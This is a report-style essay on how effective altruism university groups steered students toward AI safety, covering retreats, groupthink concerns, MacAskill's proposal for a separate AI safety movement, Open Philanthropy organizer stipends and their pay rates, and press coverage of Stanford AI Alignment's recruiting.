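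One new organizer, who had come to the movement from vegan advocacy, wanted a shorter course. The organizer's own fellowship had spent only one of its six weeks on longtermism. After a lot of reading and thought, the organizer now believed that this was the most important century in history, but might have backed away if the course had begun with so much longtermism. Another organizer disagreed, arguing that some newcomers find concern for animals stranger than concern for future people, and that students who finished a course with little about AI would soon see AI jobs all over the movement's job boards and wonder why nobody had mentioned them. That is a good argument against hiding the subject, but it leaves open how many weeks to spend on it. The second organizer's own group had found the AI week "a bit much" and made the readings on AI careers optional.

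A member of the CEA team that ran online courses said the syllabus already included readings on causes the movement might have overlooked. The team was thinking about adding something on deference and groupthink, but this staff member guessed that much of the problem came from how people treated one another, which new readings would not change. A newcomer from a university group had once said that they "should" believe longtermism or AI safety was the top cause. When the staff member asked what their actual priority was, the newcomer said mental health.

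The online courses offer a rough comparison because they used CEA's syllabus without a campus group. One facilitator taught online after deciding not to start a group in Cyprus, partly out of worry that its members would all converge on one cause. The online participants had no one above them to impress, and the facilitator thought they defended their own views more easily. Some went on to AI safety, and others to climate change, biological risks or founding charities. This fits the idea that the local group matters more than the readings, but it is one person's impression, and people who choose an online course may differ from those who join a campus group.

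### Five participants and what happened to them

In the final week of a course he taught, Banerjee asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither who chose AI safety had any background in AI. Banerjee thought something had probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI came out of the course with that answer.

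A commenter replied that two out of five was not very strong evidence of groupthink, and arithmetic supports this. If one in five of the students who sign up for such a course would have named AI safety anyway, a group of five would include at least two of them about a quarter of the time. Banerjee also didn't report asking the same question in week one, so his figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The commenter suggested listening for whether students could give reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard, but Banerjee didn't report either student's reasons.

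The story is better evidence about Banerjee himself. He spent his time urging the two AI safety students to apply for conferences, Global Challenges Project workshops and the group's advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. Banerjee was describing his own conduct, in an account that reflected badly on him, whereas Hawking had only imagined an organizer who spent a free hour on the more promising convert.

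Another reader objected that under Banerjee's standard hardly anyone would be entitled to a top priority, because few people have expert knowledge of any major problem. The reader asked whether a student needs a background in climate science to put climate change first, or in development economics to put global poverty first. Banerjee had tried to avoid this problem by setting a lower standard for students who prioritized mainstream causes, which they could reasonably have thought important before the course began. The reader saw this as deference to society at large, and doubted that causes become mainstream by a reliable process.

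The objection is a good reply to the demand for technical training, but it doesn't address a narrower version of Banerjee's worry, that students have too little time to consider the arguments. A student who prioritises climate change has probably heard it debated for years, including by sceptics, while one who first encounters AI risk in week six may have heard only the case for taking it seriously, from people who believe it. A few more months and some good opposing arguments would help the second student more than a programming course.

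Banerjee also reported that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had converged on AI safety, whether or not they knew anything about AI. The notable exceptions were people who had arrived already committed to animal welfare, who kept working on animals, and people with a strong background in biology, who went into preventing pandemics. He doubted that many in any of these groups had compared causes rigorously. The biologists' choice has an innocent explanation, since a person's skills are a sensible thing to consider when choosing a career. It is harder to explain why nearly everyone without a prior commitment chose AI safety, unless the arguments for it are overwhelming or the students were following one another.

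Some readers thought he expected too much. One wrote that undergraduates who have only just met the research on comparing causes can hardly add to it, so they should read and judge other people's arguments, and that it was no surprise if most reached the popular conclusion. This reader had sat in on Arete seminars at Ivy League universities and had seen fairly sophisticated discussion. Others answered that judging an argument is different from deferring to the people who make it. The two can look the same from outside, so the commenter's test of asking for reasons was a good one. Banerjee similarly wanted experienced members to ask newcomers why they took AI safety seriously, even if the question changed the newcomers' minds.

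### CEA's interviews

Jessica McCurdy, who by then led CEA's university groups team, replied that her colleagues were "quite worried" about how groups reasoned. When they interviewed prospective organizers, they raised several counterarguments to test whether the person understood the case against a position as well as the case for it. The most common reason for declining to support a group was that its organizers agreed with the ideas but didn't understand them. CEA told these applicants to study the arguments and apply again later. Her team sometimes accepted the wrong people by mistake, and it knowingly accepted some students who had not yet grasped an important argument, because it expected them to learn.

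McCurdy was drawn in partly by her own student group's scepticism about everything. But her reply also supports Banerjee. If the usual fault in people who wanted to run a group was agreement without understanding, the introductory course is an obvious place for them to have picked it up. Careful interviews may have kept some of them from teaching others, but did nothing directly for ordinary participants, whom CEA did not interview. Open Philanthropy also chose the organizers it paid without CEA's involvement.

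### Why retreats persuade people

Organizers valued retreats because people often came back more committed. Banerjee agreed that they did, and thought this happened because a retreat disables a person's "epistemic immune system", by which he meant the habits that normally protect people from bad arguments.

A student at a retreat is in an unfamiliar place, wants to belong, and would draw attention by disagreeing with the organizers, so the student keeps quiet. People then make confident claims about subjects the student has never studied. At home, the student could read the other side before the next conversation, but people go to a retreat to meet others rather than to read alone. After five days of this, the student has little choice but to trust the others. Reading the objections later helps less than it would have at the start, because they must overcome the unusual confidence the student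 has gained by then.

Banerjee also disliked the advice to "take ideas seriously", a phrase from the rationalist forum LessWrong for noticing when a new idea should have major consequences. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks this is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone nearly all of the time. Alexander argues that people should first learn to tell which ideas are correct, because someone who acts on every argument they cannot answer will sooner or later act on a terrible one. Banerjee complained that organizers encouraged this habit in newcomers, who had the least practice in spotting bad arguments.

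One commenter said the description matched their own retreat "almost disconcertingly", and had thought they were the only one who felt that way. Another had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran residential workshops on reasoning. Its staff deliberately used the same kind of intensity to make people more willing to change their minds, and this commenter had always recognized the danger. Many of the staff were convinced that people should work to reduce existential risks, but they taught only ways of thinking, and the commenter never heard them discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. After reading that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause, the commenter became much less willing to see the university programmes continue unchanged.

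Banerjee's own retreat complicates his theory. As president, he hosted one for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, all of whom were taking the introductory course or had just finished it. It convinced none of them to take effective altruism seriously. At the California retreat, Banerjee had been a novice among people who had mostly made up their minds, while all the participants at his own retreat were new. This suggests that the other participants matter more than the setting, though two retreats are very little evidence.

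The views of people at a retreat for longtermist organizers are also poor evidence about AI risk. They were there because they already built longtermist groups, so a visitor should expect nearly all of them to rate AI risk highly, whether the case for it is strong or weak. Many had probably also read the same few books and articles.

He felt he had failed at his own retreat, even though he knew winning people over wasn't supposed to be the goal. Nobody had given him a target for conversions. He had hosted the retreat because "that's what all good community builders do".

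McCurdy apologized for his experience, because he had attended one of CEA's own summits. She called retreats "high-variance", meaning that they could go very well or very badly, but she did not accept that they worked mainly by weakening people's judgment. In her view, most people rarely set aside time to think about big questions, and a retreat lets them do so and meet someone who has changed careers. She had found her own first few retreats intense and had often felt out of place, but in hindsight she considered them hugely valuable. It had helped that she could return to friends who would argue with her, and she wanted everyone to have a community outside the movement.

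Friends at home are a good safeguard afterwards, but they cannot supply the missing counterarguments while the student is away. A commenter suggested that facilitators act more like philosophy lecturers, who make sure students understand the arguments on each side and care little which side they choose. Organizers could do this without giving up the benefits McCurdy described.

### Two other campuses

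A former organizer at a different university told an almost identical story in the comments. This person had helped to restart a group, then left because the others would not engage with criticism of AI safety. The president and nearly all the regular members put AI first, and most conversations turned to it, except in a philosophy group that the commenter and their partner ran until they stopped. Members who prioritized AI safety got more recognition from senior people in the city's group and got money more easily. The commenter was sure that CEA would have provided funding if they had falsely claimed to prioritize AI, but they had refused to do so. Since the commenter never applied on those terms, this shows what students believed about funders but not what CEA would have done.

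An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems Banerjee described and thought "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a more accurate title. The Waterloo group helped members with projects, such as a cheap air purifier and a website that gave advice on donations, and did not mind whether they identified with the movement. It was too small to run an introductory course, and it paid nobody. The organizer's objection to the breadth of the title is fair, but Waterloo's experience is weak evidence against Banerjee's explanation because the group lacked several of the things he blamed.

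### A serious risk and a poor reason to believe in it

Some readers thought the main issue was the strength of the case for AI safety. One argued that if people can do far more good by working on AI than on anything else, a movement devoted to doing the most good should give AI more money and attention, and would be making a big mistake if it treated all causes alike. Another replied that Banerjee was objecting to groups telling newcomers they could find their own answer to an open question, then steering them towards approved conclusions. A funder who wanted more people in AI safety, this reader added, could pay for groups that were open about that aim.

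Banerjee accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem of the time. He still preferred a smaller group that reasoned well to one that produced a greater number of excellent AI safety researchers.

Someone who spends five days agreeing with confident people, with no chance to check what they say, would probably come home believing them on many other subjects too, even if what they said was false. That person's belief in AI risk is therefore poorly founded, even if AI turns out to be extremely dangerous. The faults of a retreat are also not evidence that AI is safe.

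One commenter was willing to tolerate some of this. The commenter wrote that some people need a push before they act on their beliefs and are often grateful for it later, and that others accept an idea because of the people around them and go on to do good work anyway. The commenter called the argument "messy" and did not fully endorse it, but found it hard to say that good reasoning should always come before results. Banerjee's own case suggests a possible problem with this view. The movement won him over in three months but had lost him little more than a year later, and beliefs that people hold because of those around them may not last when their company changes.

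Another commenter had asked a few people who worked full-time on longtermist AI projects for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none could say much. One charitable explanation, the commenter wrote, was that few people could give strong arguments against gravity or evolution either. But philosophers dispute longtermism, so it isn't settled in the way gravity is.

### MacAskill and a separate AI safety movement

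William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism and wrote a book defending longtermism, replied sympathetically. He said he had also felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that he might have formed very different ones among different people. He thought a community trying to change the world would always struggle to work out what is true as well, because people who expect the world to end soon see anyone who disagrees as useless at best, and as someone who may be spreading misinformation. Like Hawking, he thought local groups were tempted to focus on results that were easy to count, such as new AI safety researchers.

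MacAskill also thought that leading researchers were often less certain than students supposed. He called longtermism "highly non-obvious" and a focus on near-term AI risk even more so, and he said most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were pretty sceptical that AI threatened human existence. A commenter who lived far from the movement's main centres had thought there was a strong consensus on AI, then found that staff at the central organizations disagreed about it. Some students may therefore have deferred to an expert consensus that did not exist. The commenter wanted facilitators to end the course by showing participants survey results on what effective altruists think.

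MacAskill's main proposal was to give AI safety its own movement. People had worked on global health and farm animals long before effective altruism, but AI safety had largely developed within it and now threatened to crowd out everything else. If AI safety separated, effective altruism could focus again on a question with several possible answers. He thought effective altruism of this kind would still be worth having if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety proved wrong in important ways.

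The former Center for Applied Rationality worker had come to AI safety through effective altruist principles and objected to pushing out people who had done the same. Another reader feared that a split would leave each side with less variety of opinion. A third wondered whether AI safety needed a movement at all, since most global health work is done without one. The discussion continued into September, when Barnes (2023) cited MacAskill in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* and treated it as an open question whether effective altruists should keep building up the AI safety field or become distinct from it.

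Some campuses already had separate AI safety groups, which address Banerjee's complaint about steering but not his complaint about retreats. These groups can also present only one side of the argument, and their members may be even less likely to meet someone who disagrees.

### Students who cannot easily leave

Banerjee changed his mind and left, and he expected to stay friends with Columbia's organizers. Frances Lorenz worried about young people who might benefit from leaving but find it too hard. In *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people* (November 2023), she discussed people whom she called "Sprout EAs", who joined at university or even at school and had spent their whole full-time careers inside the movement.

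Many students nearing graduation are short of money and unsure what to do, and it is easier to continue with something familiar. The movement offers them a clear career path, a sense of purpose and friends. Someone who gets all of these from the movement has a lot to lose by leaving. Lorenz also thought the movement could fill needs it had never set out to meet, and she did not know whether anyone could prevent this.

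She described three hypothetical students. Student A already likes biology, reads the advice from 80,000 Hours and goes into research on preventing pandemics, without ever thinking very hard about longtermism or comparing causes. Student B makes friends in the local group, tries two research internships, takes a government job and tests the ideas on people outside the movement. Neither of these students worried her. Student C soon has only effective altruist friends, lives with some of them and feels that a job counts only if it is at an effective altruist organization. C might put up with a bad workplace, keep applying to these organizations long after it would have been sensible to look elsewhere, or learn to sound thoughtful to get hired.

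Lorenz was quite content with student A, whose choice Banerjee would probably have questioned. She was asking whether students were living well and could change direction, rather than whether they had reasoned well. Both concerns apply to student C. An employer or interviewer looking for careful thinking may have trouble telling C from someone sincere, and she worried that such cases could slowly weaken the movement's reasoning.

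She did not know how often any of this happened. She had heard of at least a handful of people who accepted poor working conditions, and could think of a few who resembled the desperate job-seeker, usually in a milder form. She acknowledged that other professions have similar problems, and that some of these problems come with being young.

A commenter who had joined the movement later in life had seen something similar. The commenter once told a college-aged effective altruist that the movement's collapse would be inconvenient but not devastating, because the principles mattered more and a person could follow them alone. The student was visibly offended. A community builder in Germany said her team tried to prevent such attachment by presenting effective altruism as a professional network. She also encouraged students to keep friends outside the movement and to try working elsewhere.

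## Funding records: what student organizers were paid, and the dispute over paying them

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* was partly a complaint about money. Banerjee wrote that he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to lead Columbia's group and would not apply for it again even if he returned to organizing. He gave no figure, but Open Philanthropy published its rates, so readers can estimate what a student in his position could earn.

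### How Open Philanthropy became the main payer

Before the summer of 2022, organizers could ask the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for pay if they were at one of its focus universities, or they could ask the EA Infrastructure Fund. CEA was the first of the two to withdraw. The head of its groups team explained that CEA had tried to serve focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups at the same time, and had done least well with the focus universities. Some full-time organizers there rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average and help from elsewhere at 5.1, though CEA had split its services into smaller items, which may have lowered its score. Organizers had also asked for more management, but the weekly remote calls that CEA then introduced helped less than it had hoped.

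CEA also worried that it seemed to "own" the support of student groups, and that this discouraged others from experimenting. But organizers soon had fewer funders to choose from for pay, because in August the EA Infrastructure Fund also sent most of its university applicants to Open Philanthropy. The fund's managers expected grantees to lose its monthly check-ins, which Open Philanthropy would not hold. They also thought some students might find it riskier to apply to Open Philanthropy, since a bad impression there could hurt their later grant applications, though the managers did not think many felt this way.

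Organizers therefore had a new source of money that came with little supervision. Open Philanthropy left mentoring to others, chiefly CEA, which was short-staffed. While CEA's accelerator programme was still new, McCurdy told a former organizer on the forum that CEA had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff for around 100 groups and could not keep completely up to date on each. That is about 36 minutes per group in a 40-hour week. The former organizer asked whether 25 staff would be too many, and McCurdy replied that the team was hiring but did not want to grow too fast.

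### Whom it wanted to pay, and why

In her August 2022 announcement with Zabel, Bergal described the organizers she wanted to fund. They should be open-minded, care about the truth, genuinely care about the group, and understand its subject or know where their understanding fell short. They also needed enough social skill not to put people off, which Bergal called a much lower bar than being outgoing. She was wary of ambitious students who understood little, because they could misrepresent the ideas to more people. She thought groups should have a small core of members and plenty of serious discussion, and should not spend most of their effort attracting newcomers. Hawking and Banerjee would probably have agreed with nearly all of this.

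Bergal relaxed the first two requirements in some cases, such as when stronger colleagues wanted an organizer on the team or when the organizer handled logistics and did not deal with students. She also made allowances for places far from any centre of the movement, where few people had heard the ideas and a better candidate was unlikely to appear soon. The last exception is reasonable, but it could put the least prepared organizers where they had the fewest experienced people to correct them.

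Zabel explained that organizers were paid because they had to master difficult subjects, lead discussions with very bright students, manage their peers and run large events, usually without a manager and alongside a degree. She said the best of them could find work with more prestige and security. She wanted organizing to be an attractive career, and had heard many anecdotes about low pay putting off promising people, some of whom then chose paths that Open Philanthropy thought less valuable.

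Bergal answered questions under the username abergal. One person pointed out that an 18- or 19-year-old who had just taken over a group might feel presumptuous asking for a wage, or feel wrong taking money for altruistic work. Bergal sympathized, but thought that anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester should strongly consider applying, even if they would have done the same work unpaid. She believed that people generally do better work when someone funds it. She also thought pay would show others that the funder valued organizing and that organizing did not require huge sacrifices, so more people might consider it.

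This argument differs from Zabel's anecdotes about people who turned the work down. If a student would have volunteered anyway, paying them a stipend gave the group no extra hours, so the money could help only by improving the work or encouraging someone else.

Zabel tried to estimate whether higher pay was worth it. Open Philanthropy's research had found that student groups, even at top universities, differed widely in how many people later credited them with their careers. She thought a middling group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Leaving other risks aside, she was "pretty confident" that a raise from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective if it made a very strong group 5 percentage points more likely.

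By Zabel's figures, if each group has one paid organizer who works 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500 per group. It would take 20 groups to produce one additional very strong group, for a total of $90,000, or $270,000 if each group has three paid organizers. Whether that is a good price depends on how much the funder values the members' later work, and Zabel said she could not easily share those estimates. The 5-point increase is the weaker part of the calculation, because groups may differ in strength when their universities attract different students, and paying organizers more would not change that. Zabel did not claim to know that the raise would have this effect, and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

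Bergal also named the main dangers in advance. Generous pay could attract people who did not share the funder's goals, and the funder might not notice because the results of organizing were hard to measure. The money might do more good elsewhere. The spending might also look frivolous, though she would rather explain an unusual decision than avoid it for fear of disapproval. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff and had less time set aside for student groups than CEA had had. Bergal added that it could fund too few organizers, or set the bar too low and make the community worse for the people it most needed.

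### What an organizer could earn

On the fellowship's original page, Open Philanthropy offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, and other organizers $60,000 to $95,000. British undergraduates could get £31,800 to £47,800. Part-time pay was proportional to hours, and most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. Bergal said she "definitely" did not expect undergraduates to work 40 hours, and admitted that the page did not make the part-time arrangement clear early enough.

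The annual figures confused some readers. One commenter on Banerjee's post wondered whether British undergraduates were earning about £50 an hour, which would be true if they received a full year's pay for working 15 hours a week. Another replied that pay was proportional to hours worked and that American employers commonly count about 2,000 hours as a full-time year, but did not know what Open Philanthropy did. At 2,000 hours a year, the British range comes to about £16 to £24 an hour. A later section covers the Washington Post's figures for organizers' pay and the funder's correction.

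An American undergraduate who worked 10 hours a week for 30 weeks would work 300 hours, or 15 percent of a 2,000-hour year, and would get 15 percent of the original range, which is $6,750 to $12,000. A student who worked 15 hours a week would get $10,125 to $18,000. If Open Philanthropy counted 2,080 hours as a full-time year (52 weeks of 40 hours), these amounts would be about 4 percent lower.

A later version of Open Philanthropy's page listed typical hourly rates for part-time work in the United States: $21 to $27 for undergraduates and $25 to $32 for everyone else. The lowest undergraduate rate had hardly changed, but the highest had dropped by about a third. After undergraduate stipends ended in January 2025, Open Philanthropy kept the $25 to $32 rate for graduate students.

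Banerjee suggested $15 an hour, but said he was "just throwing" the number out. Commenters compared the pay with that of ordinary campus jobs. One recalled that students at Haverford College in Pennsylvania earned $9 to $10 an hour, which the commenter did not think was a reasonable wage for anyone. In The Nation's *Your College RA Deserves a Union*, resident advisers at Columbia, who live in student halls and look after the other residents, put their pay, most of which was free housing, at $16.80 an hour.

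| Rate | Per hour | For 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original range for US undergraduates | $22.50–40 | $6,750–12,000 |
| Later rate for US undergraduates | $21–27 | $6,300–8,100 |
| Later rate for other US organizers | $25–32 | $7,500–9,600 |
| Columbia resident advisers, by their own estimate | $16.80 | $5,040 |
| Banerjee's suggestion | $15 | $4,500 |
| Haverford student jobs, as a commenter recalled | $9–10 | $2,700–3,000 |

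The resident advisers reported working 720 hours a year for $12,096, or $16.80 an hour. An organizer at the top of the original range would have earned the same amount in just over 300 hours. An organizer at the bottom earned about a third more per hour than the advisers and 50 percent more than Banerjee proposed. The pay was therefore generous for a campus job, but an undergraduate would have had to run a club full time at the highest rate to earn $80,000.

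Groups received separate funding, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Full-time organizers in the United States could also get $14,050 for health insurance, including $4,050 to cover the tax on it. Open Philanthropy treated stipends as grants to individuals and generally paid them in lump sums, so the organizers were neither its employees nor its contractors. Under the later version of the page, organizers could spend up to a tenth of their paid time on learning, for example by reading machine learning papers.

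In April 2024, Open Philanthropy put its total grants under the fellowship since 2022 at about $5.9 million. By May 2025, its grant page showed about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024, including the earlier amount. The page lists about 135 places, some more than once, so the average is roughly $50,000 per entry over as much as three years. The fellowship's total averaged about $2.3 million a year, far less than the roughly $60 million that the same team directed in 2021.

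Open Philanthropy disclosed only the total and the list of places, which don't show how much any one group received or how much of the money was spent on pay. For example, the University of Waterloo is on the list, but its group paid no organizers and, according to its organizer, spent its grants on things like catering and prizes.

The more selective Century Fellowship paid much more, offering over $100,000 a year for two years, partly to support exceptional full-time organizers. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records about $1.6 million for the fellowship's 2022 cohort. Bergal said the fellowship had funded a mix of organizers, researchers and people starting projects, so that sum is also a poor guide to what organizers earned.

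### Did the pay buy more work?

Banerjee thought paying organizers had very little effect. Pay had not made him take the job more seriously, and he doubted that it led other organizers to work much longer. He wrote that most of them came from wealthy families and so did not need the money to make time for the work. He wanted to limit stipends to students in need. He would keep pay at a much lower rate if the funder's exit survey showed that it helped somewhat, and end it if the survey showed little or no effect.

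Another organizer had the opposite experience. Before getting a stipend, this organizer felt guilty about spending time on the group and rushed the work. Afterwards, the guilt went away, and the organizer worked at least twice as many hours and felt responsible for doing the job well. Even so, the organizer agreed that the funder could pay somewhat less without losing much. Both accounts may be accurate, because a stipend frees time only for students who would otherwise need to earn money elsewhere or feel bad about working unpaid.

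McCurdy had been such a student. She worked several part-time jobs at university, and being paid to run her group let her spend that time on what she thought mattered most. She declined the money in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. A student in Bergal's question thread made a similar case from experience with other causes. The student had known organizers who worked more than 40 hours a week and were willing to be arrested, but had also seen many capable people leave for the first part-time job they could get, even one far below their abilities.

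These stories support Banerjee's proposal of need-based pay better than they support pay for everyone. McCurdy was "pretty sympathetic" to the proposal but said need was hard to track. She thought organizers should not expect pay by default. CEA had stopped paying its own, smaller set of stipends by default and now asked organizers to opt in. It also held back part of each stipend until the end of the semester, when it could check that the organizer had done the work, and it was considering whether to stop offering pay.

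An opt-in system relies on well-off students not to ask for payment. In another forum discussion, someone suggested firmer tests, such as whether the student already received need-based financial aid or was giving up a paid campus job to run the group, and wanted to cap the stipend at the university's usual student wage. Such rules would be fairly easy to apply in the United States, where universities already assess what families can pay. Open Philanthropy also funded groups in countries such as Kenya, Vietnam and Chile, and would have needed other tests there.

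### Comparisons with other clubs

Banerjee called it "weird" to be paid for running a college club, because every other student he knew of did it for free. The organizer whose hours had doubled disagreed, saying that at their university at least two environmental groups had paid help through a university fund, and a few of the larger Christian groups also paid people. Others said that university chaplains are paid, as are student union leaders in Britain and Australia.

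None of these is a close match. The British union leaders work full-time, either during a year away from their studies or just after graduating. Chaplains in the United States often need a three-year graduate degree, as one commenter noted, and earn no more than other people with that training, so the job attracts few people who only want the money. A commenter who knew British student unions said they cover clubs' costs but do not pay the students who run the clubs. This commenter thought a newcomer at a freshers' fair would expect to meet volunteers, and would think much less of effective altruism after learning that the organizers were paid.

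Bergal had wanted pay to signal that the work was valuable. Prospective organizers may well see it that way, but newcomers may conclude that the friendly organizer is doing a job. EA groups have an extra difficulty because they tell people how much good a small sum can do. Another forum commenter imagined students learning that a semester of a fellow student's organizing was supposedly worth as much as preventing three children from dying of malaria. Banerjee expected that if Columbia's student newspaper learned how much he made, it would soon publish an attack on the group.

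### "The Vultures Are Circling"

The worry that money would attract the wrong people predated the fellowship. In April 2022 the forum user CitizenTen published *The Vultures Are Circling*, about effective altruist funding in general. CitizenTen claimed to know of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and thought that word of easy money had spread, with people supposedly telling one another online, "mouth the words community building and you get thrown bags of money". CitizenTen had also heard of chat servers where people discussed how to get through the application process.

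When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted that it was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations. In the post, CitizenTen called the problem "just a whisper" and said that sincere people still far outnumbered the others. The post is therefore a prediction about how people would respond to large grants, and it gives no example of a student organizer who faked an interest in the ideas.

CitizenTen argued that more insincere people would get through however good the interviews were, and the reasoning is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder accepts 60 percent of sincere applicants and 20 percent of pretenders. If 5 of 100 applicants are pretending, the funder accepts 57 sincere people and 1 pretender. If easy money raises the number of pretenders to 30 of 100, it accepts 42 sincere people and 6 pretenders. The pretenders' share of the grants rises from under 2 percent to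 12.5 percent, even though the interviews are as good as before.

Zabel had the same risk in mind when she wrote that she hoped to fund few organizers who were "pretending to share our goals". In principle, she did not mind an organizer who worked only for the money, as long as the work was useful. But since she could not easily measure how useful it was, she preferred people who believed in it. This preference could encourage applicants to exaggerate how much they agreed with her goals.

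A former Columbia student who donated to effective altruist causes wrote that businesses also attract people who mainly want money, but can review employees' performance and dismiss those who do badly. Student clubs have little ability to do either. Someone replied that Columbia's group did not advertise paid posts and that organizers had to apply to the funder individually and be interviewed, so a student who only wanted money would first have to get deeply involved and learn that the fellowship existed. This probably kept out casual opportunists, but it would do less about an organizer who started out sincere and lost interest after receiving the lump sum.

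CitizenTen opposed the obvious remedies, arguing that stricter grants would make the funders as cautious as everyone else, tests of loyalty to effective altruist views would damage the community's thinking, and refusing to fund young people would waste talent. jenn (2025) quoted CitizenTen's post when staff at AI companies seemed likely to donate large sums. A later forum post, *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?*, used it to question whether the movement should announce publicly that many billions of dollars might be coming.

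### Pay and what organizers believe

The most serious objection for a movement that values careful reasoning is that pay could change what sincere organizers believe. One commenter on Banerjee's post thought this could happen slowly, without their noticing. A student who expects more money for promoting AI safety than for running a broad EA group will talk about AI more. Promoting something one only half believes is uncomfortable, and the easiest way to end the discomfort is to believe it. If many people in full-time EA jobs had started as paid organizers, these small shifts could add up across the movement. The commenter was unsure whether to pay students at all, but preferred paying too little to paying too much, guessing that the pressure grows with the amount.

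The expectation had some basis. Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship from its longtermist budget, and the original page described it as being for groups on "topics relevant to improving the long-term future". The announcement said that EA groups focused mainly on present-day problems could also apply. But the EA Infrastructure Fund thought that a group devoted only to global health or effective giving might not qualify, and offered to consider such groups itself, though it had never received an application from one.

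In a separate discussion, a forum user doubted that money explained the views of the movement's leaders. The user argued that most of them had cared about AI risk before effective altruism had much money, or had changed their minds early, when more movement-building money went to present-day causes. The user found the theory more plausible for people who would join later, which would include most student organizers.

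Banerjee's account gives the theory little support. He began to prioritize AI safety at the California retreat, before he became president, so his pay as president cannot have caused the change. At most, it could have delayed his doubts, but he did not say it did.

Grant records don't include organizers' beliefs, so they cannot show whether payment changed them. A researcher would have to ask organizers what they believed before the first payment and a year after it, and compare them with similar students who received no money. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had evaluated 78 organizers in the fellowship's first round, and 31 of them had received no offer. Those 31 would be an imperfect comparison group, because Bergal chose people partly for their open-mindedness and their grasp of the subject, so those who received offers probably differed from the rest before any of them had been paid.

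## Press reporting and academic research on campus recruitment

The complaints on the forum came mostly from people who had joined the movement or followed it closely. In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku, a Washington Post reporter, covered the subject for a national readership in an article about Stanford University, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. Nine months later Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an academic study of the AI safety community. Ahmed had spoken to Tiku for the article, so the two sources are not fully independent.

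### Stanford in the Washington Post

Tiku began with a first-year Stanford course on preventing human extinction. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped develop it in 2018 with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but he soon found that some cared more about an AI that might become as smart as people and destroy humanity. If this happened in the first years of the course, as Tiku's wording suggests, some Stanford students were worried about AI before Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellowship had paid anyone.

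Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student AI safety group. Edwards therefore helped direct the organization that sponsored the students whose ideas he criticized. He had observed them directly and had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

Gabriel Mukobi helped to start the student group Stanford AI Alignment in 2022. When he first heard the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe and cared more about ending animal farming. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 the progress of AI had made the warnings seem right to him. Like Banerjee at Columbia, he came to AI safety through an EA group, though apparently more slowly and without a retreat as the turning point.

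In the group's September 2022 recruiting email, which did not mention effective altruism, Mukobi wrote that AI with human values could bring "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering", while failure could mean extinction. He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. By the time of the article, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses. The group had stopped giving away Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* after an old message by Bostrom about race and IQ came to light.

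### The group's founding plan

Tiku took her most striking quotations from *The Tree of Life*, a post by Mukobi from the previous year. It depicted his plan for the group as a tree, with students from across the university as the soil, a reading group as the roots, career training as the trunk, and contacts in the profession as the branches. Mukobi called the reading-group stage "The Funnel", so Tiku was right to report that he planned to "funnel" students.

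The funnel was mainly a test of interest. Mukobi expected many students to discover in the reading group that they did not want to work on AI safety. He wrote that this was not a bad thing and that he did not want to force people into unsuitable careers. To keep promising students who might get bored or busy, he suggested reminders, free snacks and a shared spreadsheet where students could see who had done the reading. Those who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become Core Members, with regular one-to-one meetings and help finding a job.

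He estimated that an organizer working 10 hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, hold five one-to-one meetings and run an event, so four organizers could support 64 readers and 20 Core Members.

Some details would have worried Hawking. Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students who took up useful alignment work and would not have done so without the group. He thought counting people alone was probably a bad strategy, and also wanted to judge the graduates' skill. For the first session he imagined an audience "captive with free food and books for an hour". They would hear a talk on the risks of AI, discuss it, learn how much the field needed them and fill in a sign-up form. Mukobi set aside no time for opposing arguments, though a sceptic could have raised them in the discussion.

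The phrase "unaligned AI professors" sounds worse in the article than in the plan. Mukobi used it to mean academics who did not think AI alignment was worth working on. Tiku quoted him as saying that the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", but ended the quotation there. Mukobi went on to say that the group would do this until it had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until alignment researchers and the people making AI more powerful were less divided. He also made an exception for asking professors to let organizers speak briefly at the start of a class.

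The time limit makes the policy milder. The exception is harder to defend, because the group would ask sceptical professors for access to their students without seeking their objections. Those professors were probably the best people on campus to tell a newcomer where the argument was weak.

Tiku was also right about the missing mention of effective altruism. Mukobi wrote that the new group was meant partly to reach students "without the direct EA association". He reasoned that people can work on AI alignment without an effective altruist outlook, and that parts of the movement put some of them off. Several students who came to dinners with AI speakers had already heard of the introductory EA fellowship and decided not to apply. The emails openly described the subject and the fear of extinction, so nobody who signed up for the seminar could have mistaken its topic. But the students who had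 turned down the EA group might have wanted to know that the new group had grown out of it.

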